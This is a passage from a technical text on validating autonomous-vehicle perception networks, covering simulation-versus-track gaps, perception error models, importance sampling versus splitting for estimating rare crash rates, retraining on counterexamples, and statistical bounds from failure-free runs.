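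Single runs were much less predictable. In one case, the car came no closer than 4.8 m in simulation, but its closest approach on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. In another, the simulated minimum was 5.85 m, but one track run came within 1.94 m. Some of this variation arose because somebody had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

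To measure the gap between simulation and track, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. The largest difference between the real and simulated paths ranged from 5 to 11 on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. Simulations of the same run differed from one another by about 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must have come from the driving software, Apollo, or its connection to the simulator.

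Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. In the perception failure, the software did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, which led to the only collision. Because the software detected obstacles by lidar, the experiment provides little evidence about whether rendered images cause the same errors in a camera-based network as real ones.

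Track tests are also too laborious for more than a few counterexamples. Setting up this one took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

### Looking for the failure in recorded drives

Recorded drives are a cheaper source of real evidence. The search algorithm by Kim and colleagues takes a Scenic program that describes a failure and looks for matching stretches in labelled recordings. The tester can then run the perception network on the real images from those stretches to see whether it fails there too.

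The labels give each object's position, direction and lane at every moment, along with the actions it might be performing, such as following a lane. The search has four steps:

1. Convert each object's behaviour in the program into a state machine, which is a set of states such as "follow lane" and "change lane" with conditions for moving between them.
2. Assign a recorded object of the right type to each object in the program.
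3. Slide a window of fixed length along the recording until its first moment is a possible starting scene for the program.
4. Step through the window, keeping only the states that agree with the recorded actions. If an object has no states left, try the next window, and after the last window try another assignment.

In the earlier program, a car changes lane somewhere between 1 and 15 m from a stationary car. Suppose that in one recording, car 1 stands still while car 2 approaches, with gaps of 20, 14, 10, 6 and 1.4 m at successive moments. Car 2 follows its lane at the first two moments, changes lane at the next two and then follows the new lane. Matching car 1 to the program's moving car fails immediately, because the program's moving car never stands still. With the roles swapped, every moment fits. The moving car must be following its lane at 20 m, but from 14 m onwards it can be either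 following a lane or changing lane, because the program doesn't fix the distance at which it changes lane.

Kim and colleagues prove that the search finds a match exactly when the labels contain one. In a test on 20 clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it was right on 16. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were right on 12 and 9, but they had the harder task of also picking out each object in the images, and both models date from 2024. The algorithm's mistakes came from wrong labels, such as those for a left-turning car that switched to a right turn partway through. The search also slows down quickly as objects are added. Eight objects of the same type allow 40,320 assignments, and that search timed out.

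Kim and colleagues tested only the search in this experiment. They did not run a perception network on the matching clips, so the share of simulated failures that would recur in real images remains unknown. For the braking car, the program would describe a stationary car 30 to 60 m ahead in the same lane. The tester would probably have to filter for dim light separately, because the labels describe objects and their movements.

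A search that finds no match is hard to interpret, because the scenario may be very rare or the dataset may be too small. The 400 clips from which Kim and colleagues chose their 20 total little more than two hours of driving. Even a match can confirm only that the network misreads the scene, since the car in a recording does not react to the network's mistakes.

### Failing for the same reason

A network can miss a car in both a simulated picture and a real one for different reasons. At dusk, it might miss a rendered car because the car's edges look unnatural, and a real car because the contrast is poor. The real recording would then seem to confirm the simulated failure, but an engineer who studied the rendered picture would fix the problem with edges instead of the one with contrast.

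In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a network relies on the same evidence in a real picture and its synthetic counterpart. They search for a small change to each picture that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that change most form a map of what the output depends on. They then compare the two maps.

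They applied this to 96 real road pictures, ten image generators and three networks, which makes 2,880 comparisons. One network output a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic picture ranked high for appearance and matching output, but the maps ranked among the most different. Because the rankings are relative to the same set of pictures, about 13.5% of comparisons would fall into this group even if the two rankings were unrelated. The correlations are more informative. Agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement between maps, with rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.22, so matching outputs are poor evidence that the network produced them in the same way.

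The method did detect a difference that Safaei and colleagues deliberately created. They trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch added to the corner of the picture, and another to keep using the road. The two copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original network's, but the first copy's map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. A similar control did not work for the other two networks. Maps computed in a second way agreed well with those computed in the first way only for the drivable-area network.

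The study used single images and did not select cases in which the network failed, so it doesn't show that the method can separate real failures from rendering artefacts. A map takes about a second to compute, so using maps is a reasonable way to choose which counterexamples to examine more closely.

### From a failure to a frequency

Estimating a crash rate requires a realistic mix of situations and a realistic description of when the network makes mistakes. The 2% of simulations that failed in the junction experiment is not a crash rate, because the timings were sampled evenly within chosen ranges and real pedestrians' timings are not distributed that way. A search guided by robustness distorts the share of failures further, because it is designed to find them.

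A perception error model provides the second of these. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) describes what the car perceives as the true scene plus an error, and models the error without generating sensor data. The simulator sends the true objects to the model, which drops or shifts some of them and passes the result to the planner. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian et al., 2023) uses nuScenes recordings to build such models and compares cars with a camera, a lidar or both.

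Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulator doesn't need lifelike pictures if its simulated perception errs in the same situations as the real one. This avoids the camera's part of the sim-to-real gap, since the error rates come from real photographs. They built their model as follows:

1. They ran the object detector YOLOv3 on photographs from KITTI, a public set of road images, and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 obstacles.
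2. They described each obstacle by 14 scene variables covering its type, position and rotation and how much of it was hidden.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict from these variables the probability that YOLO would find the obstacle.

The predictions were only moderately good. Given one obstacle that YOLO detected and one that it missed, the model assigned the higher probability to the right one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. KITTI's labels leave out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge also affect detection. Their model cannot produce phantom objects.

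They used it in CARLA for the braking test used earlier to compare three robustness scores. A car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, until the lead car brakes abruptly. The following car brakes when it detects an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. A run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step, the error model determines at random whether the following car detects the lead car, and nothing else in the run is random. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the car never crashed.

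### Importance sampling, step by step

Ordinary random (Monte Carlo) sampling estimates the probability of a crash as the share of runs that crash. With N runs and a true probability μ, the relative error is about 1/√(Nμ). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 1% therefore takes about 10 billion runs.

Importance sampling makes perception errors more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If p is the probability of a run under the real error rates and q its probability under the inflated ones, each crash counts as p/q instead of 1:

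estimated probability = (1/N) × the sum of p/q over all runs that crash

The braking car that starts at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, crashes if its network misses four images in a row. If the network misses each image independently with a probability of 1%, the probability of a crash is 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs on average to produce one. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in 16 ends in a crash, and a few hundred runs are enough for a good estimate. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and dividing this by 16 gives the original crash probability of 10⁻⁸.

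A flat miss rate of 50% works badly in longer runs. It also adds misses when the cars are far apart and a miss has no effect, which makes the whole run extremely unlikely under the real error rates. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead let a program learn where to add misses:

1. Start with inflated rates that are close to the real ones and depend only on the distance between the cars.
2. Simulate 100 runs and sort them by robustness.
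3. Take the least safe few per cent and adjust the rates to make such runs more common, giving more weight to the runs that are more likely in reality.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten stages in total.
5. Simulate 100 final runs and apply the formula.

Raising each weight to the power 0.1 in step 3 shrinks the differences between the weights. Otherwise a single run could outweigh all the others, and the learning would stall. The learned rates stay close to the real ones while the cars are far apart, but the detection rate falls as the cars approach the distance at which a failure to brake would cause a crash.

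| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Flat 50% miss rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Flat 50% miss rate | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

### Testing the estimate

The flat miss rate produced the most crashes and the worst estimates. When the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000, its estimate rose about 18,000-fold. Such a jump happens when a few rarely sampled runs carry almost all the weight. Most samples miss those runs, so the estimate is usually too low.

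The adaptive estimate could be too low for the same reason. Innes and Ramamoorthy could not check it against ordinary sampling, which would need about 200 trillion runs to produce a single crash at that rate.

Innes and Ramamoorthy later tested adaptive importance sampling on a problem where its estimates could be checked. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), they simulated a car changing lanes and counted how often it broke each of four traffic rules in 100,000 ordinary runs. The table compares those frequencies with the estimates from adaptive importance sampling and another method, splitting.

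| Rule | Ordinary sampling, 100,000 runs | Adaptive importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Adaptive importance sampling underestimated the probability of failure by a factor of more than 1,000 even in the best case. For the rule about holding up traffic, it found more violations as it learned, but its estimate of the probability of a violation fell, apparently because it was learning to produce an unlikely kind of failure and missing the common kind. The braking test is simpler, since the car only has to detect one vehicle and brake, so the estimate for that test may be more accurate, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ could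 still be far too low.

Splitting was much more accurate. It starts with 250 runs and discards the 25 with the highest robustness. It replaces each one by copying a surviving run up to the moment when its robustness first fell below the current threshold, then simulating the rest afresh. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so 20 stages reach events with a probability of about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and 100 stages reach events with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For the rule violated least often, splitting's estimate was about seven times the reference value from ordinary runs, but that value is uncertain because those runs contained only about five violations of the rule.

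Adaptive methods can still be good at finding failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary sampling found none. To estimate the probabilities, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs. These guarantees cover sampling error, but they don't correct for a wrong perception error model.

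### Twenty separate mistakes or one bad scene

As an example of a rare crash, Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a detector that is 99% accurate and causes a crash only if it misses 20 images in a row, or one second of video. They calculate the probability as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. As with the eight images in the opening example, this holds only if the misses are independent. If the detector misses every image in one scene out of 100 and none in the others, the probability is 10⁻².

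Most real networks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A simple model for them is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an image depends only on whether the network missed the one before. If the network misses 1% of images overall and a spell of misses lasts L images on average, the probability of missing a given 20 images in a row is

0.01 × (1 − 1/L)¹⁹

| Average spell of misses | Duration at 20 images a second | Probability of 20 misses in a row |
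|---|---|---|
| 1.01 images (independent misses) | 0.05 s | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 2 images | 0.1 s | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 images | 0.25 s | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 images | 1 s | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole scene | whole approach | 10⁻² |

Lengthening the average spell from one image to two raises the probability by 32 orders of magnitude, a far larger effect than that of any other factor in this calculation.

Even very rare bad scenes can have this effect. Suppose the network misses every image in one approach out of a million, and its misses are independent in all the others. The bad scenes account for only about one miss in 10,000, but they cause almost every crash and raise the probability of a crash from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁶. A test set of a few thousand images would almost certainly contain no such scene.

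The error model in the CARLA test includes some correlation between successive images. A car that is mostly hidden in one image is usually mostly hidden in the next, so its predicted miss rate stays high. But once the 14 variables are fixed, the model samples the errors in each image independently. If low sun blinds the real camera for a whole approach, the model represents those misses as a slightly higher miss rate across all approaches.

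If each miss has a probability of 1% and misses are independent, the probability of seven in a row is 10⁻¹⁴, close to the published estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If misses instead came in spells of five images on average, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.6 × 10⁻³. The car would then crash about once in 380 runs, and ordinary sampling would easily have found the failure. These figures are only illustrative, because the real miss rates change with distance. At most, the published estimate shows that unrelated misses are very unlikely to cause this crash, not how often a shared cause, such as low sun, would do so.

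Long spells of misses also happen outside simulators. The dummy in the track test went undetected for at least a second. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real drive at 25 mph towards a stop sign that was partly hidden by a person and also went undetected at first. These are single incidents, so they show that misses can be correlated but not how often this happens.

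### Error models with memory

In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain to make Apollo intermittently fail to detect a vehicle it was following. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

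In a jaywalking scenario, by contrast, the detector found the pedestrian in every image, but the software sometimes restarted its tracking, as in the Tempe crash. When the restarts were frequent, the car did not brake. A realistic error model therefore needs both long runs of missed detections and frequent tracking restarts.

Several newer models also include correlation in time. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine a Markov chain for missed detections with random measurement noise in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. Without simulating every case, they derive conditions under which a car with adaptive cruise control stays close to its target on average. These conditions do not rule out an occasional crash, because they only bound the average.

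*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares vehicles that go undetected at random with vehicles that stay hidden, for example behind a lorry, while keeping the average number of detected vehicles similar. The persistent gaps misled a traffic-light control program more than the random ones did.

Other studies insert errors to measure their consequences. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, inserting errors in about half. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in position brought vehicles closer together without a significant increase in collisions. The simulations identify which errors are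 harmful but don't measure how often a particular detector makes them. For that, Nascimento and colleagues point to hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks that learn time-correlated errors from recorded data.

More flexible error models can also expose weaknesses in the planner. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) imitates modern detectors more closely than earlier models did, and the errors it generated raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This stress-test figure does not estimate the risk on the road.

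To estimate a frequency for the braking car, a tester should fit the error model to video of whole approaches, because separate photographs do not show how long misses last. It would also help to sample some conditions, such as glare or an unusual paint colour, once per approach and keep them fixed. The tester can then repeat the estimate with shorter and longer spells of misses. If the estimates range from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, the data do not support a single number.

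### A checklist for accepting a counterexample

Suppose the falsifier reports a crash in dim light with a robustness of −13.3, in which the braking car starts at 20 m/s, 50 m from a stationary car. Five checks help an engineer decide whether to act on it. The first four need only the simulator and a person to look at the pictures.

1. **Is it physically possible?** The speed, light and positions must be able to occur together, and everything must move as real objects do. A stationary car at dusk passes easily. A car with midday reflections on a dark road does not, and neither does a pedestrian who appears from nowhere.
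2. **Could the car have avoided the crash?** With perfect perception, this car stops 6.7 m short. After the half-second delay it has 40 m left and needs to slow at 5 m/s², and its brakes can manage 6. The measures of braking and steering effort that Kaul and colleagues use for recorded errors can help with more complicated situations.
3. **Is the label correct?** Someone should look at the pictures and confirm that the car is visible and the right size for its distance. If no person could see it, the remedy is probably a better sensor.
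4. **Does it survive small changes?** The tester should repeat the run unchanged, in case the software behaves differently each time, and then vary the conditions slightly. Between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s and between 49 and 51 m, this car always stops with perfect perception and always crashes on radar alone. If a run in this range ends safely, the network must have detected the obstacle. Fremont and colleagues expect tests that vary less between simulations to be easier to reproduce on a track.
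5. **Does it appear in real data?** The tester can search recordings for similar scenes and run the network on them. If there are none, a team can park a car at dusk and film it from several distances. Until someone has real pictures, the failure remains plausible but unconfirmed. If the network reads closely matching real scenes correctly, the rendering is the likelier culprit, and the simulator needs fixing before the network does.

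## Using failures to retrain and redesign the system

A counterexample that passes these checks shows that something has to change, but one failure is rarely enough to identify what. If the braking car hits a stationary car at dusk, the network may have missed the stationary car because of the darkness, the car's colour or its position in the image, and each explanation calls for different training images. Engineers therefore collect many failures and look for what they have in common.

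### Looking for a shared cause

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues filled an error table with 500 pictures that the detector SqueezeDet had misread. Thirteen of them showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

A count like this should be compared with how often the generator drew that combination overall. If the combination appeared in 2.6% of all the generator's pictures, we would expect 13 in 500 by chance. The table should therefore also include the pictures that the network read correctly.

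For numerical features, Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. It is easy to interpret the resulting weights the wrong way round. If failures occur at every sideways position but only in dim light, sideways position gets a large weight and brightness a small one, although brightness is what matters. They explain this, but then treat the features with the largest weights as the ones to which the network is most sensitive. A plot of robustness against each feature that includes the safe runs is harder to misinterpret.

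For the braking car, it makes sense to group crashes by scene before looking at speed. Every crash that the camera could have prevented starts in the region of uncertainty, regardless of why the network failed, so engineers can't learn anything about the network from a cluster of crashes at around 20 m/s.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes finding failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, and then retraining its neural network. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to it, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer.

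Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. If c is its distance from the line in metres, the formula is

G(1.5 − c ≥ 0)

In many tests, the aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and would have failed at once, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement to

F[0,10] G(1.5 − c ≥ 0)

The aircraft then has 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and must stay there until the run ends, at 30 seconds. Both formulas are in metric temporal logic, and the search used the VerifAI toolkit.

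The search varied six scene parameters: two coordinates for the aircraft's starting position, its heading, the cloud type, the rain and the time of day. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the images and simulated the aircraft's motion. The parameter ranges excluded starts from which the aircraft could not reach the line in time, so perfect perception could have prevented every failure.

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In about 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway altogether 9.1% of the time. Plots of robustness against each parameter showed three problems:

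- In the early morning, when the light was dim, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, it veered off completely. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings.
- On clear afternoons, its performance rose and fell irregularly. At 2 pm it did better under heavy cloud than under a clear sky, the reverse of 8 am.

The third problem was puzzling because the pictures were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, once with shadows on in the simulator and once with them off. The fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.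 This is much better evidence than a pattern in a table, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. Every run then met the requirement, so the steering controller works when its inputs are right. This test reuses the perfect-perception model to find the faulty component. The result doesn't rule out fixing the system with a controller that better tolerates perception errors.

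Fremont and colleagues chose to retrain the network, using new training sets of the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the search ranges | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton points from the search ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes, with more from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

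Half the images in the last training set came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth. The aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing after this retraining, though it still typically strayed several metres from the line. Along the rest of the runway, it did worse than after training on either of the other new sets. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a real aircraft, but TaxiNet was only a prototype.

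Most of the improvement, from 55% to 82%, came from images chosen without regard to the failures. The new training images also came from the same runway, simulator and ranges as the test runs, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match between training and testing. The failures themselves are more convincing, because the team that found them did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training and so could not aim at known gaps.

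### Do failures make better training images?

The 2018 study of SqueezeDet is an early argument for retraining on failures. The network had learned from 1,500 generated road pictures and scored above 98% on an ordinary test set for both precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and recall (the share of real cars that it reports). Dreossi and colleagues added 750 misread pictures to the training set and tested the new network on other misread pictures. Adding pictures found with Halton sampling raised precision by 16.1 percentage points and recall by 14.6. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised them by 4.9 and 4.5.

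This comparison favours the misread pictures, because they showed new scenes and the cropped ones did not. A comparison with 750 new pictures chosen at random would have been fairer. Fremont and colleagues ran a test of that kind in the TaxiNet study. They took the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs and continued its training with 20% more images. Extra images of ordinary scenes raised the figure to 85%, images concentrated on known failures left it at 82%, and images of the runway crossing alone lowered it to 73%.

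A better way to use failures may be to let them set the mixture of training scenes. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained driving models for a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They sorted the scenes into four levels by how much warning the car gets. After each round of training, they generated more scenes for the levels with the most failures, but every level kept a share of the mixture. One model, ReCogDrive, then planned a collision-free path at 75.1% of the critical moments, compared with 69.1% after the same amount of training with equal shares. When the shares were fixed after the first round, the figure was 72.3%, so measuring the failures again after each round helped.

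*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. A language model and a clustering algorithm sorted experts' descriptions of past failures into categories, a second model diagnosed new failures, and a video generator produced similar situations for training. On recorded drives, the collision rate of one planner's intended paths fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. With retrieved recordings of similar situations instead of generated videos, it fell only to 0.28%. A second planner's rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. The failures came from training drives and the collision rates from separate drives, but the planners never controlled a car.

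For object detectors, which are closer to the braking car's network, recent results are mixed:

- *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) trained YOLOv5m with artificially repainted objects. Repainting only the images that the network still misread early in training worked better than repainting all of them, and used 25% less data.
- *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) added synthetic images without targeting failures. The best mixtures raised YOLOv11's accuracy score by 7.6% on one dataset and 30.6% on another.
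- *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) started with 86 real photographs. Adding 25% more images, all synthetic or derived from other pictures, lowered YOLOv8n's score from 0.691 to 0.633.

Extra images can evidently do harm, and these results don't give a general rule for how many to add. None of these detector results comes from closed-loop tests, so they don't show whether a vehicle would crash less often.

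### How a repair goes wrong

An easy mistake is to test a retrained network on images from the same search that produced its training images. Dreossi and colleagues used half of each batch of misread images for training and the other half for testing. Both halves contain the old network's mistakes, found by the same sampler in the same scenes, so a retrained network can do well on the test half and still make new mistakes on other images.

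When the researchers searched again after each retraining, they kept finding new misread pictures. The first batch took about 6 hours to find, the second 14 and the third 26, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. This slowdown is better evidence of progress than the scores on the spare halves.

The remedy is to run a new search on the new network, with different random seeds. A Halton sequence has no seed and returns the same points every time, so the tester must scramble it or start at a later point in the sequence. The tester also needs a held-out set of scenarios, because a new search over the same roads and cars can't show whether the repair works on others. Luo and colleagues used 200 scenarios to choose between versions of a network and kept another 200, built from different recorded drives, for the final test.

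A repair can also cause failures elsewhere. In the third round of the SqueezeDet study, all four retrained networks had lower precision than the second round's best network on both earlier batches of misread pictures. Their scores on the ordinary test set stayed above 98%, so that test would not have revealed the loss. Keeping old data in the training mixture limits this damage. When Luo and colleagues left it out, ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%, compared with 4.3% when old data made up half the mixture. The tester should also rerun every earlier counterexample after each change.

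For a braking system, the most likely new failure is needless braking. Luo and colleagues normally pair each pedestrian scene with an otherwise identical one in which nobody steps out. Without these pairs, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its planned progress on the empty road fell from 67% of the expert driver's to 22% because the network had learned to brake for parked vehicles. The final test therefore has to include a requirement such as R5.

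Improvement on fixed images may not carry over to closed-loop driving either. Retraining another of their models, AutoVLA, raised its share of collision-free plans at fixed moments in a drive from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when it controlled the simulated car, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before retraining. They then trained it on situations that its own driving had led to, and the collision rate fell to 12.3%.

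Finally, the network may learn the simulator's peculiarities. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) compares plain simulator images with versions that a learned generator made more realistic. In a crude simulation of Mars, the search produced much worse errors on the plain images, apparently because they looked unrealistic. Retraining on those failures would correct errors that real camera images would not cause.

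The obvious safeguard is to test the retrained system on real photographs that were not used in training, and then on a track. On a test track, the original ReCogDrive passed a pedestrian dummy safely in one of five trials, and the version retrained on fixed images did so in four. The version with further closed-loop training, which had performed best in simulation, did so in only two. With five trials each, a gap as large as one against four would arise by chance about one time in five. The track results therefore suggest that the best version in simulation may not be the best on the road, but the trials are too few to rank the versions reliably.

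### Changing the car instead of the network

Designers can also fix a failure by changing another part of the system instead of retraining the network. Suppose, as before, that the braking car's network misreads one scene in 500, always among the darkest 2%, and then misses the obstacle for the whole approach. Extending the radar's range from 30 m to just over 43.3 m, the stopping distance from 20 m/s, would make that speed safe regardless of the camera's output.

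Other changes to the car are less promising. Removing the half-second delay would still leave a braking distance of 33.3 m. If the delay remains, the car would have to decelerate at 10 m/s² to stop within 30 m, which is about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. But the car could drive more slowly in the dark, since the existing radar is enough at 16 m/s.

The table compares the options for random starting speeds between 10 and 25 m/s and random starting distances between 30 and 60 m from the obstacle. It includes only crashes that a perfect camera would have prevented.

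| Change | Highest speed that is safe on radar alone | Crashes per 100,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 m/s | 55 |
| Retraining that removes nine in ten misread scenes | 16.2 m/s | 5.5 |
| Radar range of 43.3 m | 20 m/s | 15 |
| Both | 20 m/s | 1.5 |
| Limit of 16 m/s in the dark | 16.2 m/s | 0 |

Successful retraining prevents more crashes than the longer radar range, because with the longer range the car still depends on the camera above 20 m/s. But the figure of nine in ten is an estimate from a finite set of pictures, and the next version of the network may be worse. The radar's benefit at 20 m/s and below doesn't depend on the network. The speed limit, which looks like the best fix, works only if darkness is the cause. If the network were missing dark paint instead, the car would still crash in daylight, so a fix that relies on a suspected cause needs a targeted test like the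 one with the aircraft's shadow.

A later TaxiNet study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), tested both retraining and redesign. It measured the share of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Retraining on images from those states reduced the share by 20%, although on another runway the retrained network did worse from some positions. The redesign added a second network that recognises dangerous images and slows the aircraft until they pass. This reduced the share by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%, but the aircraft sometimes has to stop. The two results may cover different conditions, so they are only roughly comparable.

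A change to the car requires a new search, just as a new network does. The longer radar range shrinks the region of uncertainty from 27.4% of the starts to 7.6%, so the tester has to recompute the region before searching again. A longer-range radar may also react to more steel plates and roadside signs, so the tester has to repeat the tests for needless braking.

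## What can be concluded when the search finds no failure

When a search of the repaired car finds no crash, the conclusion depends on how the search chose its runs. Runs chosen at random put an upper limit on how often the car fails, which runs chosen by an optimiser do not provide. With either method, showing that no failure exists would still require a proof. The proofs that researchers have completed for braking cars cover a model of the camera rather than the camera itself.

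### How many clean runs are enough?

If a car fails in a share p of all runs, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 299, the probability of seeing no failure is just under 5%. After about 300 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. The last column of the table assumes 40 seconds per run, the shortest time that Tuncali and colleagues reported for their simulator.

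| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 33 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 14 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 3.8 years |

A system can have a serious flaw even when the bound on its failure rate is correct. In the previous section, the unrepaired braking car had 55 preventable crashes per 100,000 random starts because its network misread one scene in 500. That car would get through 300 random starts without such a crash 85% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that the rate is below 1%, even though the network misreads the darkest scenes.

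The runs have to reflect how common each condition is in real driving, as with any estimate of a crash rate. The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs, so a team that tries 20 such networks has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for combining tests with proofs that fixes the number of tests in advance for a similar reason.

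### Clean runs from an optimiser

Random sampling can miss a rare failure even after thousands of runs. In the ARCH-COMP competition, the transmission benchmark's car never broke its speed limit of 120 in 15,000 random runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.02% of inputs drawn that way break the limit. Yet FReaK found an input that breaks it in only about five runs.

ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, also found no failure in ten searches of the same car. Its clean runs can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because annealing bases each input on the scores of earlier ones. A thousand such runs may all be small variations on one safe drive. Vin and colleagues make the same point about falsification in general.

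A guided search that finds no failure still provides some evidence if the tester knows how reliably the search finds failures. The tester can estimate this by planting a failure, for example by making the network miss every obstacle in the darkest 2% of scenes, and running the same falsifier ten times. If it finds the planted failure only twice, finding none with the real network is weak evidence that none exists. If it finds the planted failure every time, failures of that size and kind are probably absent, although a smaller or more unusual one might remain.

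### What the split would need to become a proof

Analyzing the car separately from its network helps to find failures, and in principle it could also help to prove that there are none. The proof would need to show that from every start outside the region of uncertainty, except those from which the car could not stop in time even with perfect perception, the car stops in time regardless of its camera's output. It would also need to show that from every start inside the region, the network detects the obstacle in time for the car to stop.

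Algorithm 1 proves neither half, because it only samples the starts and the always-wrong camera it assumes is not always the worst case. A proof of the first half would have to cover every start and every sequence of camera outputs.

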